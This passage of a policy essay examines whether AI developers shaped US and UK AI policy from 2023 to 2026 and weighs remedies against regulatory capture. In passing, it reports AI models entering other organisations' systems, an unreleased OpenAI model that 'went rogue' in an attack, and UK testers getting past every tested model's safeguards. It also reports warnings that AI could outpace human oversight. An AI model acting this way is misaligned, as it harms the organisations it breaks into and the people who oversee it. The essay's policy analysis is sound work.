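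Electoral politics explains the pact's timing, since midterm elections were five weeks away. In a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But polls can't explain why the pact was so weak. Austin cites others in which 57 per cent wanted immediate federal regulation and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. A president who followed these polls would have signed something stricter. Trump probably needed to be seen to act and chose the option he disliked least.

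### The FTC investigation and the Super Intelligence Force

The morning after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had attended the ceremony. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency also planned to make executives testify.

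The investigation is hard to reconcile with any claim that the industry as a whole has captured Washington. It could be ordinary enforcement, since both companies had disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems, or it could be punishment for asking to slow down. Accounts differ on when it began. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, write that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, apparently a reference to the July attack. If so, it was not prompted by Amodei's essay. Austin says it began only several weeks before her article of 12 October, so the essay could have prompted it.

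The political explanation is more plausible because the FTC was also investigating METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models and sells nothing to ordinary consumers, and because an FTC official said of the contest with China, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." METR may simply hold useful evidence, however. Meta had also disclosed an incident, but the first reported demands went to two companies whose chief executives had called for a slower pace. The FTC may well send more demands, so this pattern could disappear.

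On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have.

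Kupor was a senior partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has campaigned for light regulation, and Michael was an executive at Uber. Kwak would expect such people to find investors' arguments familiar. They may also have got their jobs because Trump knew they agreed with him, in which case they held those beliefs before they were appointed. Ferguson's place on the force creates a different problem, because he is investigating companies whose success he is supposed to promote.

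### A standards authority without the SEC

With the federal plan stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic prepared their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

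SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself, partly because some members thought CAISI had too few resources.

SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes offenders. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm generally can't leave FINRA and keep serving the public.

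| | FINRA | Federal plan of July 2026 | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public overseer | SEC | SEC | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided | Undecided |
| Funding | Member firms | Undecided | Developers |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Undecided | None announced |

Without the SEC's oversight role, SAFA would share FINRA's self-regulatory label but lack the reason firms obey FINRA. Austin argues that FINRA works only because of that oversight. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, a Roosevelt Institute article, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies, but not as a substitute for public regulation. Self-regulation can fail even with SEC oversight. FINRA's own 2009 review found that its examiners had missed chances to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud, which the SEC also missed.

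Still, these three developers first sought a body under federal supervision, and the administration did not agree on one, so the lack of oversight was not what they had wanted all along. A private standard may also be better than none, because it could let auditors compare companies by the same rules, which Congress could later make compulsory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July when a federal regulator still looked likely, argues that such a body's effectiveness would depend on its design.

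SAFA could eventually help its founders against their rivals, because it would decide which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation. The organisers did not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round, but might do so later. Some people in the industry feared a barrier to entry, which is the danger Stigler described. For now SAFA would have no legal power to keep anyone out of the market, although large customers or insurers might refuse to deal with companies that lacked its approval.

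According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive of the AI safety standards body they are reportedly forming. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before advising the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. He would bring government contacts to the job. The approach became public three months after he left the White House, but by itself it doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected his advice.

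### Money, friendship and older beliefs

Some of the influence on Washington was financial. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. Google, Meta, SpaceX and the investment firm 8VC sponsored the launch of a government AI tool on the day of the Accord. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept investments in more than 400 companies with ties to AI while advising the president. He had ethics waivers and denied any conflict of interest.

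Incentives like these can work without changing an official's beliefs. Donations may have helped OpenAI get meetings, but they did not spare it from the changes to Sol or the FTC's demands. Sacks's case is harder to interpret, because light regulation suited both his investments and his opinions. If he had sold every investment and kept giving the same advice, money would be a weaker explanation for that advice.

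There are also signs of cultural influence. Standing with the executives on the White House driveway, Trump praised their "big, powerful, very rich, very smart companies", which is close to what Kwak means by status. Huang's phone call and Zuckerberg's advice suggest personal access that few consumer advocates have. Trump also accepted that companies could police themselves, only weeks after several had disclosed serious failures to do so.

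Either capture or a committed opposition to regulation might lead an official to trust the companies despite those failures, but Trump's record points to ideology. He promised to cancel Biden's order before most of these executives became his allies. Amodei sat at the same White House table as Huang, and Altman had his own meeting with the president, but neither won him over. The people around Trump seem to have influenced details, such as the length of the review window and perhaps the fate of Bessent's plan, more than his basic attitude.

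The change of government in January 2025 supports the same conclusion. Kwak's theory suggests that beliefs that had become part of an agency's culture would survive a new president, as deference to banks survived at the New York Fed. In AI policy, the president revoked the main federal order within hours of taking office. The experts at CAISI still ran tests and talked to developers, but a few politicians made the decisions, and the views they already held mattered more than what any agency had learned from industry.

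## United Kingdom policy decisions, 2023 to 2026

Britain has had three prime ministers since frontier AI became a political issue: Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and, since July 2026, Andy Burnham. Unlike in Washington, policy stayed much the same when the governing party changed. Existing regulators apply existing law, UK AISI tests models with developers' consent, and no government has passed a law on frontier AI. This continuity could be a sign of capture, but it could also reflect good evidence for the approach or pressures that every prime minister faces, such as weak economic growth.

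### Extreme risk reaches Downing Street

In a March 2023 white paper, Sunak's government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI and proposed no new law for the time being. A DeepMind executive welcomed the white paper, which contained little about extreme risks. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". In June he announced that their companies would give the government early or priority access to models. He also appointed Ian Hogarth to chair a £100 million body that became the Frontier AI Taskforce and later UK AISI.

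The change of emphasis came soon after a meeting with executives and could be a sign of capture, but Sunak was hearing the same warning from elsewhere. In March, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and many other researchers had called for a pause. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Hogarth had written in the Financial Times in April that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and that governments should slow them down. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built such models, but slowing the industry down would not obviously have made him money. Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board, and nobody on the board worked for a leading developer.

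Critics of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 said its focus on catastrophic misuse and loss of control suited developers, because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from discrimination, job losses and the market power of a few companies. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a more careful version of this criticism. Its members thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow idea of high-stakes safety and worried about "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink".

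Kanishka Narayan, AI minister since September 2025, partly agreed. In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, he called Bletchley "a very insular, elite conversation" among some 250 people about very long-term risks (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He preferred the summit he had just attended in India, where he said 250,000 people had talked about harms they were already experiencing.

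Developers disagreed about extreme risk, so Sunak could not have absorbed a single view from them. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought the fears absurd. Sunak's conclusion suited developers more generally. A few days before the summit, he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Bengio was worried about the same danger but wanted regulation.

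Sunak's argument for waiting to regulate has continued since he left office, including among people well outside AI policy. In September 2026 the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that powerful AI systems must be understood and controlled before governments turn to regulation, as Harding (2026) reported in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*. Bailey may have heard the argument from developers, but an official who dislikes writing rules about things he can't yet measure could also have reached it on his own.

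### The promised bill

In its manifesto for the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the new government said only that it would seek to establish the appropriate legislation, and it listed no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary promises binding and to put UK AISI at arm's length from ministers.

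In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the AI bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright. That autumn, in evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the human rights committee that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year and that the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Other witnesses called the government's approach deregulatory, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

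The bill that Kyle described would have placed fairly little new burden on developers, since it would have held them to promises they had already made at Seoul. Fierce industry resistance is therefore not an obvious explanation for the delay, although companies do value being able to change their promises.

By February 2026 the government had not worked out what a bill would need to cover. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan about an analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. He replied that he had not seen a single review of that kind. Officials had looked for gaps one harm at a time. They had found, for example, that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and had asked Parliament for powers to bring those chatbots under it.

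Onwurah also asked whether the government would give UK AISI a basis in law. Narayan said the institute's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to think changing its design would improve it.

Seven months later that assurance looked weaker. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe described the earlier access as a system of patronage and added that officials suspected the US government now also had a say in access.

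In October the government proposed a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. An official who had absorbed the developers' view would probably have kept defending voluntary access instead. Ministers may have been reacting more to the summer's incidents at OpenAI than to Anthropic, but either way they were no longer relying entirely on companies' goodwill.

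### A growth plan by a technology investor

Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, in January 2025 and accepted nearly all of its 50 recommendations. The plan recommended much more public computing power, faster planning permission for data centres and wider use of AI in public services. It also recommended continued support for UK AISI and looser rules on text and data mining, which is the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, including to train AI models.

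Clifford's declared interests included Entrepreneur First, the investment company he co-founded, which backs people starting technology businesses. Such businesses stood to gain from cheap computing power and looser copyright rules. He held this interest while he was writing, whereas his job at Anthropic, which has attracted more attention, came later.

The declaration did not make Clifford's advice neutral, but it makes hidden influence on ministers a less likely explanation. Starmer wanted a plan for growth and chose a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, so he could have predicted most of what Clifford would recommend. The appointment is therefore evidence of the government's priorities before Clifford had written anything.

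The plan also led to a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies, a decision that is hard to explain as simple deference to American ones. Narayan told the human rights committee that he thought about AI in terms of "strategic leverage". He wanted Britain to buy from several suppliers so that it could bargain with them, and he said the country had lost out in cloud computing by failing to build its own companies.

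In the same answer, however, he counted the Gemini teams at DeepMind's London offices among Britain's strengths, although Google owns DeepMind. This is a small example of what Kwak means by identity. British officials may find it easy to think of DeepMind as one of their own, because its founders built it in London and many of its staff still work there. One remark is weak evidence, and DeepMind's jobs and skills in London are real. But a minister who thinks of the company as a national asset has a reason to listen to it besides the quality of its arguments.

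### Paris, a new name and the memoranda

On 11 February 2025, at the Paris AI summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries supported, including France, China and India. Three days later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic.

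The government said the Paris declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Amodei similarly called the summit a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to security risks and the speed of development. This resemblance is weak evidence of capture, because a government with a large intelligence service would consider national security without prompting from an American executive.

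The US government is a more likely influence. Vice-President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation in a speech in Paris on the day of the refusal, though Downing Street denied that it was following the US. One Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had little choice but to be "downstream of the US", and that American developers might stop working with the institute if Britain looked too restrictive. If ministers also worried about losing the developers' cooperation, the institute's dependence on them had begun to affect foreign policy. That influence would not require ministers to admire the developers or believe their claims.

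Narayan was not in office when Kyle renamed the institute, and he told the human rights committee that his information was second-hand. He said that AI increasingly had national security implications and the new name had probably helped to recruit people with a security background. Dropping bias from the institute's work pleased the Trump administration and annoyed campaigners who had already thought the Bletchley agenda too narrow. It may also have spared developers some awkward findings, but the institute kept the work that embarrassed them most. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

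The government signed two more memoranda with leading developers that year.

| Developer | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Use of Claude in public services; work with UK AISI on security |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Possible investment in data centres; AI in public services; sharing technical information with UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | An automated materials laboratory; AI tools for British scientists; safety research with UK AISI |

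In each of these documents, the same department is seeking investment from a company, considering buying from it, and arranging to test whether its models are dangerous. A British official who hopes that OpenAI will build a data centre has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company, even if she thinks its latest model is unsafe. The Office of Thrift Supervision had a similar reason to avoid quarrels with the firms it oversaw, because it depended on their fees.

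That pressure is material, and it would work on someone whose beliefs had not changed. Governments have long been in the same position with car makers and drug companies, which they try to attract and also have to inspect. But a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine in Britain, while an AI company can release a new model without approval. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, put this comparison to Narayan. He replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that the institute's early testing, together with enforcement after release, was an appropriate starting position.

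### Copyright and AI training

Ministers began the copyright dispute with a position close to the developers' and then faced organised opponents who also had money and prestige. The dispute is therefore the best British comparison with the unfinished AI bill, where the people who wanted action had much less money and prestige.

Under British law, a company that copies copyrighted work in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs the owner's permission. The law makes an exception for non-commercial research. In 2022 the Conservative government proposed extending this exception to any purpose, with no way for owners to opt out, but abandoned the idea in early 2023 after the creative industries objected.

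Labour proposed a milder version in December 2024, in a consultation with four options. Its preferred option would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had reserved the rights, and would require them to be more open about what they used.

The government's proposed opt-out would have let developers copy work unless the rights holder objected, whereas existing law requires them to get permission first. To prevent copying, a photographer with 10,000 pictures online would have had to mark her own website and then find some way to deal with the copies on her clients' websites, on news pages and on social media.

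Leading developers wanted more than the government offered. OpenAI asked for a broad exception, and both OpenAI and Google objected to parts of the preferred option. Ministers had looked for a compromise rather than simply adopting the companies' position, but they had started from the same assumption as the previous government, that an exception was needed to attract AI companies.

On the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, and national newspapers ran a joint campaign on their front pages. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, tried to amend a data bill to make developers disclose which works they had used. The Lords backed her amendment by 272 votes to 125 in May 2025. The Commons removed it, and the Lords sent versions of it back several times. The Data (Use and Access) Act passed in June without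 the disclosure requirement, but it obliged the government to publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months.

By then Kyle had expressed regret about naming a preferred option. Liz Kendall, who replaced him that September, promised a reset. In December the government published a summary of the more than 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option. The creative industries had urged their members to reply, so these people were not a random sample of the public. In its March 2026 report the government said it no longer favoured the opt-out, but it did not choose a replacement.

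Copyright law had still not changed by the autumn of 2026. At Labour's conference, Narayan said copyright made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in Britain, according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it also lacked the power stations and data centres to build it, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasons for not passing a new law on AI companies thus included the copyright law that musicians had defended against those companies.

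Narayan's claim is too broad. A developer can buy licences, or train its model abroad and sell it to British customers. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the British company Stability AI but dropped its main complaint about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy. On that ruling, the law discourages training in Britain but gives British artists little protection from models trained elsewhere. It also does not stop anyone in Britain from using a superintelligent model built in California.

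Captured officials tend to keep a view after its support has gone. Ministers retreated under pressure from voters and peers, which doesn't look like capture. However, they may have retreated to limit the political damage without changing their minds, and we can't tell whether Kyle changed his.

The AI bill is a more useful comparison because the same department dealt with the same developers in both cases. The developers did not get what they wanted on copyright, where newspapers and famous musicians fought back, but the delay to the safety bill continued when the opposition came mostly from charities, academics and backbenchers. Ordinary interest-group politics explains this difference well. Cultural capture could still help explain why two governments in a row thought first of a copyright exception. But they could also have done so because they wanted to attract AI companies, which Labour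 had openly said was one of its aims.

### Parliament's demands and Burnham's compact

Many British legislators wanted stricter rules after hearing extensively from the industry in 2025 and 2026. The human rights committee held ten oral evidence sessions, and Google, Microsoft and Meta all appeared. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the committee called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its members thought developers had "far too much freedom" to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said that no country, including the UK, had an approach that was fit for purpose, according to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

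A second committee focused on frontier models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards. UK AISI had no legal right of access to models, developers had no duty to report incidents, and ministers had no power to stop a release. The committee also wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, a decision that governments at Seoul had left largely to the companies.

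These reports are good evidence that the industry has not captured Parliament, but weaker evidence about ministers, who do not have to follow their recommendations. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan had told Liam Byrne, the second committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The government missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the human rights committee. Campaigners and academics complained to Burnham about the missing reply and what they called a continued failure to regulate, in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The government replied on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

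Ten days later Burnham sounded much more alarmed. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and that humans must always keep control of it. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

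- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The four guardrails in Burnham's speech were close to what several leading developers were already asking for, which weakens what might otherwise be the strongest British evidence against capture. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister said that his intervention had come partly from conversations with "the leading players in the labs, including Anthropic", some of whom had told him that intervention was needed. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. By then Amodei and Altman had both called publicly for a slower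 pace or for government help, and their companies were planning a standards body that would also cover incident reports and outside auditors.

Putting an international agreement first suits companies too. In February, executives from Meta and Microsoft had told the human rights committee that they would welcome more harmonised rules around the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than twenty, and a global agreement can take years to reach. Burnham said common principles should come before a British bill, for which he gave no timetable. But most of the best models come from the United States and China, so a British prime minister has good reason to want an agreement that covers them. Burnham had been offering Britain as an "honest broker" since September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported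 in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

He also had sources other than the companies. The day before he spoke, UK AISI had warned him in a letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though its staff stressed how uncertain they were. They told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Developers that present their safeguards as adequate would not welcome that assessment.

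The institute is not a fully independent source on AI speeding up its own development, because much of what anyone knows about this comes from inside the companies. Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had gathered there. But some of the prime minister's evidence came from the government itself. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had apparently involved AI tools.

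Burnham could have made the same speech because he had good evidence, because he trusted Amodei and Hassabis, or both. The October clause on inspections is better evidence against capture, although it attracted far less attention. Several developers wanted some outside checks, but a legal power for a foreign government to inspect them at its discretion goes well beyond what they had proposed. The clause was not yet law when Burnham spoke, and he acknowledged that the bill would not deal with all the problems AI raises.

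### Growth, investment and Washington

Starmer's government was not noticeably softer on AI than on other industries, which counts against the idea that AI developers had captured ministers. On Christmas Eve 2024 it asked regulators across the economy for ideas that would help growth. In January 2025 it replaced the chair of the competition authority because it wanted a stronger focus on growth there too. The interim chair, Doug Gurr, had once run Amazon's British business, and his appointment worried people who track moves between industry and government. But the government's push for growth also covered housebuilders and banks, which had no stake in how governments test AI models.

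Investment gave ministers a further reason for caution. When Trump visited in September 2025, the two governments announced a Tech Prosperity Deal, and American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. With slow growth and little money to spend, the government could be wary of upsetting such large investors without sharing their outlook.

The case for American influence is strongest in early 2025. The postponed bill, the refusal in Paris and the institute's new name all came within about five weeks of Trump's inauguration, and developers had not publicly asked for the refusal or the new name. But following Washington did not bring Britain much security. The United States suspended the technology deal that December over unrelated trade disputes. Two months later, the peer Russell Rook asked the minister, Narayan, whether Britain was backing the United States as "the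 main horse in this race". Narayan called the country a key ally and listed the other governments he had been meeting. By October 2026 ministers were asking for powers to inspect companies that are mostly American, which is hard to explain as deference to Trump.

The pursuit of growth explains more of the period, including the continued absence of a bill. It does not explain why ministers thought that a narrow law on a handful of companies would significantly reduce Britain's growth. They may have taken that belief from the industry, which has often argued that regulation stifles innovation. Both committees rejected that view. The business committee thought that people would adopt AI more slowly if they did not trust it, and Narayan himself told MPs and peers that people too often assume a trade-off between innovation and safety. To measure the trade-off, ministers would have needed to compare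 the cost of a bill with the harms that existing law fails to prevent, but in February 2026 the minister responsible had not seen a list of those harms.

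## Measures against cultural capture and how well they work

Kwak doubts that any government can eliminate cultural capture, because officials and companies have to deal with each other and form ties when they do. His remedies aim to limit it, and reformers first designed several of them against material capture. Some loosen the ties between officials and industry, some give other groups more contact with officials, and others make officials defend their beliefs. Status is probably the hardest of his three influences to counter. He suggests that prosecuting bankers, where the facts justify it, might lower the prestige of finance, but a government can't prosecute people for that purpose alone.

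### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation moves supervisors away from a company before they become too comfortable with it. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how bank regulators had followed up their own concerns. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) rotated the lead supervisors of large banks every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had no such rule for its case managers, who coordinate its dealings with large banks. Examiners of two banks said case managers seemed biased and mentioned possibly inappropriate informal meetings with a bank.

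The FDIC replied that case managers work in regional offices, visit banks only occasionally and are themselves a safeguard against captured examiners. GAO limited its rotation recommendation to the largest and most complex banks because rotating everyone could be onerous, and it later repeated the recommendation, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The examiners' stories are anonymous and come from a small sample, so they show that a risk exists but not how much rotation would reduce it. Despite its own rotation rule, the Fed did not pursue an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank until the bank was close to collapse, though it had recorded problems there since 2018.

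Florida's restaurant inspections provide a better measurement of the effect of rotation. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after allowing for differences in strictness between inspectors. They think inspectors probably pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant. If so, rotation helps even when inspectors haven't become friends with the people they inspect, but the result can't be used to measure how much friendship matters.

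A kitchen is also much easier to learn than a frontier model. If a government tester needs six months to understand one developer's systems, she spends a tenth of her time learning if she moves every five years, and half of it if she moves every year. Distance has another drawback, since Kwak accepts that close relationships can help the two sides share useful information and cooperate. A developer may tell a tester it trusts about an odd result that it would not send to a stranger.

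Cooling-off periods stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a set time, and Kwak suggests making them longer. Senior US officials generally have to wait a year before lobbying their former department, and former British ministers have to wait two years before lobbying the government. The length matters in cases like that of Matt Clifford, who stopped advising the prime minister in 2025 and joined Anthropic in September 2026. A one-year ban would have affected his work there for a few months at most, while a two-year ban would have kept him from lobbying the British government until some time in 2027. Longer bans may discourage talented people from entering government, and they do nothing about officials who arrive from industry with its outlook.

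A stronger professional identity may work better for those officials, as the Dutch survey of financial supervisors suggested. The FDIC already tries to promote "a culture of independence and public service", according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020), but it is hard to check whether such a policy is working.

### Public advocates and tripartism

US bank regulators had far more contact with banks than with consumer groups. In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy called tripartism, which gives a nongovernmental organisation full access to the regulatory process, so it can see a company's evidence and dispute it before the regulator decides. The organisation can also sue over violations itself, including those the regulator ignores. Under tripartism, a civil society group could enforce California's SB 53 alongside the state's attorney general. Kwak adds that competition between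 several such organisations should make it harder for an industry to win them all over.

Access does little for a group that can't afford to use it. More than three-quarters of the comments on US AI policy collected for *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* were too short for its analysis, and individuals wrote about 80 per cent of those short comments. Schwarcz (2014), in *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, traces the imbalance to Stigler's point that companies organise more easily than their customers.

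Paying an advocate is one solution. Many US states fund an official who argues for households when electricity companies want to raise prices. California lets consumer groups challenge insurers' proposed rates and recover their costs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions* (2024), a newspaper found that the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, had taken campaign money from people with industry ties despite pledging not to take money from insurers. Consumer Watchdog, one of the groups that challenge rates, then requested his department's correspondence and later sued for it. It lost at first and appealed. It has also accused his office of pushing through rate increases without proper review.

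Consumer Watchdog clearly doesn't go easy on the regulator to stay on good terms with it. But the headline figure of billions is an advocate's own claim, and years of litigation take up everyone's time. Insurance is also a simpler case than frontier AI, because policyholders mostly want fair prices and reliable cover. One AI advocate might concentrate on catastrophic risk, another on discrimination or lost jobs, and each would annoy some of the people she was supposed to represent. Critics of the Horizon fellowships already object that philanthropists have pushed officials towards catastrophic risk. A government would probably need several advocates, with security clearance to see some of the test results.

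### Devil's advocates and outside review

More balanced meetings won't help much if officials never question what they already believe. Kwak suggests that agencies could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. For example, when British ministers assumed that a narrow AI bill would hurt growth, a devil's advocate would have argued that it wouldn't, and ministers would have had to produce evidence.

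Bank regulators have a milder version of this. The Fed and the OCC hold "vetting" meetings, where managers, examiners and specialists discuss findings about large banks, and the OCC records disagreements between examiners and their superiors. FDIC examiners told GAO that managers had changed or deleted findings without asking them. One examiner in charge found out only from the final report. GAO recommended that the FDIC hold meetings with a written record of dissent, and the FDIC largely agreed.

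Vetting can also make things worse. David Beim found that layers of vetting at the New York Fed had weakened examiners' findings. The written record is therefore probably the most valuable part. Even if a manager overrules an examiner, the dated objection stays in the file, and investigators can read it if the bank fails.

Raghuram Rajan's warning at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference in 2005 shows the limits of relying on devil's advocates. Rajan was highly regarded, and he spoke directly to Fed officials two years before the financial crisis. They listened, replied and kept their policy, so a rule requiring officials to hear and answer dissenters would have changed nothing.

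Giving dissenters a veto would go too far, since most warnings of disaster are wrong or early. A better rule might require both sides to state in advance what evidence would settle the question, and to set a date for reviewing it. Rajan's critics could have said what they would expect to see in banks' accounts if he was right. This would have made it harder to keep an outdated belief without noticing, though it might not have changed policy.

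Outside reviewers have an advantage over an agency's own devil's advocate because they have different colleagues and careers. Kwak mentions advisory boards and the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He thinks wider academic advice might have drawn bank regulators' attention to Robert Shiller's research on housing bubbles. But he warns that industry can capture academics too, and Wei's interviewees raised the same concern about university AI laboratories. Publicly owned computing power and experts on the public payroll would let reviewers test more claims without a developer's help, but neither would give them access to an unreleased model.

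Choosing the reviewers is itself political. *Honest Brokers* cites research on congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5 per cent of the papers they cited appeared on both sides of politics. President Trump's 2025 order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" directs agencies to use research that is transparent and reproducible. Hardly anyone outside the company that developed an unreleased model can reproduce a test on it, so a strict reading of the order could make officials discard the best evidence of danger as well as the developer's reassuring claims.

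### Disclosure and independent testing

Information dependence needs a different remedy. A government can make developers disclose what they know, and it can have someone else check.

US banking provides unusually good evidence that the checking matters. State and federal agencies take turns examining most state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months that the banks do not choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervisors. Some of these changes began as the federal turn approached, so a bank's disclosures evidently depended in part on which agency would examine it next.

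States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and the researchers found no sign that stricter supervisors reduced new lending, though the stricter supervisor was not necessarily right every time. If developers behave like banks, their safety reports should become franker when an independent tester is due.

However, testing a model is harder than counting overdue loans. The Council on Foreign Relations article on a possible US regulator points out that there is no settled science of evaluating frontier models. Models become too capable for the standard tests, results often come without a margin of error, and a developer may change a model after it passes. A certificate could make officials more confident than they should be.

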